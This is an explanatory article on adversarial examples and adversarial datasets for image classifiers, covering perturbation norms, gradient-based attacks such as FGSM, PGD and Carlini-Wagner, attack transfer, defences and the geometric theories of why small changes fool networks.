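# Adversarial examples and adversarial datasets for image recognition

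## How an image classifier decides, and what counts as fooling it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what is in it, such as "cow" or "panda". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels people have given to a set of photographs, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a cow. The trained network works well on photographs that resemble those in the set. However, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the resulting image is called an adversarial example.

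In a second line of research, people collect ordinary, unedited photographs on which models fail, often because the models rely on background or texture, and publish them as test sets called adversarial datasets. Whether making a model more resistant to tiny edits also helps it on these photographs has been hard to settle, partly because "robust" refers to several measurements, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

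### From pixel values to a label

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three pixel values, for the brightness of its red, green and blue parts, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and one brightness step is 1/255.

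Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the classifier as a function F that turns this list, x, into a much shorter one: a probability for each class the classifier can name. Inside the network, layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear step after each, produce one raw score per class. A last operation, the softmax, converts the scores z into probabilities p:

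p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

Here m is the number of classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and the "confidence" that papers report is that probability. Confidence means less than the word suggests, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. A classifier with ten classes divides all the probability among those ten even when the picture shows something else.

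### Loss and gradient

The network's parameters, written θ, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training searches for values that give a low loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network's answer is for an image x with correct label y. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

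To lower the loss, the training program has to know which way to move each parameter. It computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes while the others stay put. The same calculation works with the roles swapped. Hold the parameters fixed, treat the pixel values as the things that can move, and the result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. If an entry is +2, then raising that pixel value by a small amount h raises the loss by about 2h. If it is −2, lowering the pixel value does the same. For a small perturbation δ the effects simply add:

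J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

where g is the gradient and n the number of pixel values. The gradient is thus a record of how each pixel value affects the loss, and anyone who has the parameters can compute it. It belongs to one model and one image, and it is accurate only close to that image.

### The size of a change

An attacker who could change an image without limit could simply replace a panda with a gibbon, so the problem is interesting only if the change, or perturbation, is small. Researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that an attack may use. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attack change every pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget limits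 the combined change across the whole image, which an attack can spread thinly over many pixels or concentrate in a few.

Two changes to an image can have the same ℓ2 norm but very different ℓ∞ norms. Suppose all 150,528 pixel values change by exactly 4/255, or about 0.0157, which adds a faint haze to the whole picture. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.0157, and the ℓ2 norm is 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Now suppose 37 pixel values change from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, which adds a handful of glaring dots. The ℓ2 norm is √37, again about 6.1, but the ℓ∞ norm is 1, the largest possible.

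An ℓ2 budget also means little without the image size. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 pixel values, an ℓ2 norm of 6.1 is 28 brightness steps per pixel value if every value changes equally.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per pixel value discards differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. This is a good argument for limits below 1/255, but calling changes of 4/255 or 8/255 small has to be justified by what people can see.

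### Scores, access and targets

Many of the experiments use one of two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its standard form, 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly.

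Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged counts as one of those perturbations, and it can be far lower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

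Nobody can check every perturbation. At 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of combinations for a CIFAR-10 image can have 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might fool the model on some of those images. Proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer gives a lower bound but, as Carlini and Wagner note, is much harder in practice.

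The result also depends on what the attacker can access. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or nothing from the model at all. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute on its outputs, compute perturbations on the substitute, and try them on the original. Attack transfer occurs when a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access because a black-box attacker can use a substitute in this way.

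An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The field's best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is an untargeted attack on a picture of a panda. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after each pixel value was changed by about one brightness step, "gibbon" with 99.3%. In targeted attacks, the choice of target matters a good deal, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

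### Altering, selecting and photographing

Researchers can find a classifier's failures by altering images or by running a model over many existing photographs and keeping the ones it gets wrong, which is how ImageNet-A was made. They can also photograph objects under new conditions, such as from an unusual angle or in an unusual place, and test the model on those photographs.

These methods provide different kinds of evidence. An altered image can be compared with its original, so the alteration is clearly what caused the error. But an attack searches for the worst case, so its success does not show how often such an image would occur without a search. Photographs selected because a model misclassifies them show errors on real images, but the selection determines that model's failure rate, so only other models' scores are informative. New photographs taken without consulting any model can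 be used to measure error rates under the conditions in question. Their weakness is that several conditions tend to change at once. A photograph of a cow on a beach has different light and perhaps a different camera, as well as different ground.

All of these depart from the usual test, in which a researcher shuffles one collection of images and splits it at random into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same source in the same way. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test images. It is natural if the test images are unedited photographs and synthetic if a program altered them, for instance by adding blur or noise. Such blur is the same for every model, whereas an attack computes its perturbation against a chosen model, so a model that is accurate on blurred images may still have poor robust accuracy.

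### Shortcuts

A shift matters most when a model has been getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass predicted the label "cow" nearly as well as the animal did. Background can also lead a network to report animals that aren't there, as when one captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

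Grass here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of what makes the object that object. Geirhos and colleagues also call a decision rule a shortcut if it succeeds on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them.

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why a network would settle on such a rule. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Testing on held-out pictures from a random split cannot reveal which rule the network learned, because all three score well. The network had learned position, and its accuracy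 fell to that of random guessing when stars and moons appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the rule the experimenters intended, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

The same thing happens where mistakes do more harm. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, such as a metal token in the picture, and these helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases.

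Geirhos and colleagues also count as shortcuts certain fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. If they are right, some adversarial perturbations may work by altering shortcuts, and the problems studied in the two lines of research would share a cause. Experiments would have to test this, because the definition alone does not establish it.

### Where a norm and the human eye part company

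The budget in the definition of robust accuracy is a proxy for whether people would see the same thing in both images. This proxy can err in either direction.

Images that look alike can be far apart in ℓp distance. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two 32-by-32 pictures, a dog and a horse, before and after a slight rotation or shift that fooled a classifier. The ℓ∞ distance between the original and altered versions was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed. Ordinary perturbation budgets are far too small to include such changes, so high robust accuracy doesn't show that a model can withstand them. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations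 and shifts.

Images that are close together can also look different. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images in one of three conditions: unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered by a similar amount to fool people too. The images came from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For the digits, they measured alterations by the number of changed pixels, called ℓ0. The table gives the average share of labels that people got right.

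| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 5% of pixels (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The changes behind these results were large. An ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 is more than 25 brightness steps, about three times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool anyone. Their study therefore refutes the principle that a small norm guarantees likeness, but does not show whether the principle fails at the smaller limits used in most later work.

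Making a model more resistant to adversarial perturbations can cause errors when a change within the perturbation budget alters the right answer, because the model keeps its original answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment with images of digits edited so that people read them as a different digit. More resistant models matched people's labels less often on these images.

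Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, studied much smaller changes. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 42 people who gradually strengthened a perturbation until they could just see a difference from the original. In a photograph of a cat, changes to 288 red values became visible at a median of 62 brightness steps when the values were scattered, and 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. Both perturbations change the same number of values by equal amounts, so at any given strength they have the same size under every p-norm, and no choice of p-norm can explain the difference in visibility.

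Their data also suggest that "imperceptible" is too strong a word for 4/255, one of the usual budgets. In a test with a photograph of a panda perturbed by a simple attack, the median participant noticed something when the total change was equivalent to about 4 brightness steps per pixel value. These participants were looking for a change and could flip back to the original, which someone shown only the altered picture could not do.

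One alternative to the norm is a distance that better matches human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. But a distance built from a neural network can have that network's weaknesses. *LipSim* (2023) describes an attack on DreamSim, another learned distance, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The attack raised the average DreamSim distance between originals and their altered copies from 0 to 0.6, a large value on that scale, though the pairs looked the same to people.

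Researchers can at least compute norms exactly and compare results, but they also use norms out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, and that half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had.

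## Attacks on a known network: how a perturbation is found

Spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters long before anyone tried to fool image networks, and by 2004 researchers were studying how to evade simple classifiers of that kind. The work of Szegedy and colleagues was surprising because they fooled some of the best networks available with such small changes to the images.

### The first search

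Szegedy and colleagues had the network's parameters, so theirs was a white-box attack. They started from an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value of x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here f gives the network's label, and the condition on pixel values ensures that the result is still a valid picture. The condition on the label is awkward for a computer, because a label either changes or stays the same, and a failed attempt gives no hint of which way to move next. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for label l, which falls gradually as the network's probability for l rises:

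minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The constant c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of c and solved the problem for each one with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. The result only approximates the smallest perturbation, because a neural network's loss can have many separate low points and the routine may stop at any of them.

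They tried this on several small classifiers of MNIST digits, on the ImageNet network AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change to those photographs, as a root mean square over all pixel values, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness steps. The changes to digits were larger, at about 0.06, or 15 to 17 steps, for two networks with hidden layers.

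To test whether the perturbations depended on accidents of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. All three got about 2% of unaltered test images wrong. Perturbations computed to fool A on every test image raised B's error to 26.2% and C's to 5.9%. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the errors rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size left both below 3%. So the perturbations could fool a network trained on different images, but rarely did at their original size.

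### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search needs many gradient computations for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sign keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation with the same ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. For an ℓ2 budget, the best step would be ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. This step makes larger changes to the pixel values that affect the loss more.

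A classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying the inputs by the weights (2, −3, 1) and adding up the results, and then turns the score s into a probability for the correct class with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3):

- The score is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the probability is 0.67. The classifier is right.
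- The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.67) times the weights, or about (−0.66, 1.00, −0.33). Its signs are (−, +, −).
- With ε = 0.15, the step leads to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15).
- The new score is 0.70 − 1.05 + 0.15 = −0.2, and the probability is 0.45. The classifier is now wrong.

No input moved by more than 0.15, but the score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.9 because all three changes lowered it. There are eight ways to move each input up or down by 0.15, and only this one changes the answer. The next most harmful leaves the score at 0.1. Randomly chosen directions would fail seven times out of eight, and with thousands of inputs the chance of picking the right combination is close to zero.

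Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for a logistic classifier. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for a neural network, but the same step still gave an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST for a network with hidden layers, which had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. A step of 0.25 changes a pixel by 64 brightness levels, which is far too much for a photograph, but they argue that it is acceptable for digits because the images are nearly all pure black or white and stay readable.

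*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produces errors on about 63 to 69% of ImageNet images for any ε from 2 to 32. A step sixteen times as long therefore makes little difference, probably because a long step soon leaves the region around the original image where the gradient is accurate.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take short steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent, the basis of both their attacks and their training:

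xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

1. Start at a random point within the perturbation budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a sign step of length α, which is shorter than ε.
3. Project (the Π in the formula): move any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
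5. Restart from another random point, and count the attack as a success if any run changes the answer.

In the three-input example with α = 0.1, the first step from the original input leads to (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), where the score is 0.1. The second step would lead to (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), but projection moves it back to (0.35, 0.35, 0.15), where the single-step attack also ended. The two methods agree here because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In a neural network the signs change along the way, and the repeated attack can adjust its direction at each step.

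How robust a network appears can depend on how much effort goes into the search for a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples computed against it during training, a method called adversarial training. They then attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
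| Fast gradient sign | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% after a single sign step and 45.8% after 20 steps, with the same perturbation budget of 8/255 for both attacks. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the bound was still falling when the tests ended.

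A search that follows the gradient uphill can end on a minor peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than theirs. They acknowledge that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist, but their evidence suggests that this kind of search would have difficulty finding it.

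### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent tests whether a fixed budget is enough to change the answer. Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of finding the smallest sufficient change and looked for a better substitute for the awkward condition on the label. Their ℓ2 attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

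Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score for class i, before the softmax, and t is the target class. With κ = 0, f is the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, and it stays at zero once the target's score is at least as high, so the solver cannot reduce f by increasing the target's lead. With a larger κ, f keeps decreasing until the target's score leads by κ.

In the three-input example, f is the score itself as long as the classifier is right. For c = 0.06, the best perturbation is (−0.06, 0.09, −0.03), which lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.28 and leaves the answer unchanged. For c = 0.1, it is (−0.10, 0.15, −0.05), which lowers the score to 0, the border between the two answers. This second perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.187. A sign step needs ε = 0.117 to reach the border, and it has a larger ℓ2 norm, 0.202, but a smaller ℓ∞ norm, so which of the two perturbations is smaller depends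 on the norm.

Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search. They use raw scores because, near the original image, the target's probability is so close to zero that it hardly responds to small changes. For an objective built on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. In a comparison of seven objectives, the best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the result.

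"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and letting the solver adjust v. It also rounds the finished image to whole brightness steps. Earlier attacks had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly affects a large perturbation but can undo a very small one.

The gains were greatest for targeted attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a random target class, the fast gradient sign method reached the target for only 2% of images, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use whatever ε worked. A version that repeated the step succeeded for 99%, with an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.01. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack succeeded every time, with an average norm of 0.006, or about 1.5 brightness levels. Most of the improvement in success came from repeating the step, and the new objective mainly made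 the change smaller. The ℓ2 attack took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but none of the attacks needed more than a few minutes per image.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change to the image was. Their informative result is therefore the size of the changes needed, rather than the 100% success rate. Projected gradient descent limits the size of the change in advance, so its result is the success rate within that limit.

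### One pattern for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work on most images. Their algorithm goes through a collection of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's answer, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds for that photograph, then projects the pattern back into the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, the patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on about 78 to 94% of photographs not used to compute them. An attacker who has such a pattern only needs to add it to an image. Printed patches apply the same idea to physical scenes.

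These rates measure how often the pattern changes the network's answer for a photograph, including changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are not the same as one minus robust accuracy.

### Attack transfer

An outsider seldom has the gradients of a commercial system, but can compute a perturbation on a substitute network, or surrogate, and use it against the system. This attack transfer can work without any trial queries, but its success depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step perturbations. Perturbations computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Those computed on a separate adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those from an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%. A developer who tested the network only with ordinarily trained surrogates would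 have concluded that it was almost immune to these attacks.

Attacks do not transfer equally well in both directions between two networks. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

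Researchers have since published more than a hundred methods for improving attack transfer, most of them with high success rates. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed these methods and tested them under common conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and, usually, ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) as the surrogate. They tested the altered images on ResNet-50 itself, seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The table shows some of the methods that modify the gradient step. The last column is calculated from their figures and excludes the surrogate.

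| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Published average of all 13 | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Repeated sign steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 100.0% | 64.6% | 15.1% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
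| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

Taking repeated steps fools the surrogate almost every time, but it fools other networks less often than taking a single step does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the longer search exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, makes the search less sensitive to such details. Other methods average the gradient over resized, shifted or shuffled copies of the image. Still others, such as MEF, look for perturbed images around which the loss stays high. Transfer to ViT, a vision transformer, is harder because its design differs greatly from that of ResNet-50.

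AdaMSI-FGM is newer than VMI-FGSM but performs clearly worse. Wang and colleagues found that some newer attacks of several kinds also failed to beat older ones, and they blame the choice of comparisons. For example, some papers that proposed transforming the image compared their attack only with attacks that modify the gradient step, which are often weaker. A new attack can then seem like progress even if it doesn't improve on the best existing attack of its own kind.

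The benchmark's averages also need to be read with care, because they include the surrogate, on which the attack is white-box. This inflates the scores of methods that transfer badly. Repeated steps trail the single step by 2.6 percentage points in the published averages, but by 7 points when the surrogate is excluded. The effect is larger for attacks computed on four networks at once. The basic version has a published average of 66.8%, but averages 52.2% on the nine targets that were not used to compute the attack.

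The success rate also counts every altered image that a target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong unaltered. This probably explains why repeated sign steps score 39.7% against the adversarially trained target and VMI-FGSM only 41.9%, although VMI-FGSM's overall average is nearly twice as high. Most of that roughly 40% is likely to be mistakes the target would make without an attack. These rates are for a budget of 16/255, so they are not comparable with results at 4/255 or 8/255.

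Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Among image-transformation methods designed for targeted attacks, the best had an average success rate of 41.3%, again including the surrogate, but it succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network. One method designed for untargeted attacks did better, averaging 56.6%, but it also reached only 0.2% on that network.

### When a search finds nothing

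Anyone with the network can verify an adversarial example, but a failed search is much harder to interpret because the attack itself may be at fault, as defensive distillation showed. This early defence trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first, and it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the training had made the raw scores about 100 times larger. After the softmax, the winning probability was so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and several of the attacks had no gradient to use. When they built the objective on the raw scores instead, they found adversarial examples for every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a random target class, the perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for an undefended network. The defence had mostly disabled the attacks rather than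 removed the adversarial examples, which is one reason researchers now test defences with bundles of different attacks such as AutoAttack.

Szegedy and colleagues could not say how often a network would meet an adversarial example without a search. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number picked at random is almost never rational. Their tests with random noise fit this idea. Adversarial perturbations fooled each of their three MNIST networks on every test image, but random noise of the same size raised the error rate from about 2% to at most 2.6%. Even with noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, about half the answers were still right.

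## Mathematical arguments: why small changes suffice and what can be guaranteed

Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers explains how such examples could be rare yet close to almost every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier. Several mathematical arguments address this gap. Each proves a result about a simplified model, so its relevance to photographs depends on how closely they resemble the model.

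### Many small pushes in the same direction

The first of these arguments comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who attribute adversarial examples to linearity. A linear classifier, like the earlier one with three inputs, scores an image by the weighted sum of its pixel values, w·x, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. With n pixel values and an average weight magnitude of m, a fast gradient sign step of ε changes the score by εmn. The change in score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

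Suppose a two-class logistic classifier takes an image with 150,528 pixel values, and its weights are all 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel value by 4/255 moves the score by only 0.0000157. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total is 2.36, enough to take the classifier from 76% confidence in the right answer to 76% in the wrong one. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically 0.0000157 × √150,528, or about 0.006. A perturbation computed to make every change push the same way is therefore √150,528 ≈ 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

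This fits the observation in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) that in real networks the boundary between two answers usually lies far from an image in random directions but very close in a few particular ones. It also explains why adding random noise to training images failed as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on noisy digits, and the fast gradient sign method still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, against 89.4% without the noise. Training on adversarial examples brought the rate down to 17.9%.

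Tanay and Griffin object that the argument ignores growth in the original score w·x. If n grows while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the perturbation's effect and the original score both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the larger images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

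The example with weights of 0.001 illustrates the objection. Suppose mid-grey scores zero and every pixel value differs from mid-grey by 0.25. If the signs of these differences all match the signs of the weights, the score is about 38, and changing it by 2.36 does not reverse the answer. If the signs match no better than chance, the score is around 0.1, and the same change easily reverses the answer. So the √n ratio explains why a computed perturbation works so much better than noise, but a classifier's fragility also depends on how strongly its weights align with the images.

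Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was entirely black or entirely white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and use the whole right half. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient turned the right half grey and then the opposite shade, so the classifier's answer changed only when a person's would have too.

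Their own explanation is boundary tilting. Suppose the first of two inputs is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of the first input is perfect, and its boundary is 1 unit away from every example. A classifier that uses the sign of (first input + 10 × second input) is also perfect on these examples, but its boundary is only about 0.1 units away, since changing the second input by 0.1 reaches it. Both classifiers have the same test accuracy because the data never vary in the second direction. Photographs have many such directions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 effective dimensions out of 150,528.

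In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training has a similar effect on deep networks.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Tilting cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because they can also occur among valid data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a task in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on.

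A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack using projected gradient descent then moved points while keeping each on its own sphere, so the right answer could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

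They also proved a theorem that explains this. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only 0.10 above the equator, so most points have an error nearby. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer still.

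An average distance of 0.10 is therefore the best any classifier can achieve on this task at an error rate of 1%. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances measured for all of them were close to the limit. Changing the design made little difference because the networks were already about as robust as their error rates allowed.

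The theorem assumes that some errors remain. With unlimited data, a simple network with squared units learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for two such spheres. Errors are avoidable here, even though high dimension makes a small error rate harmful.

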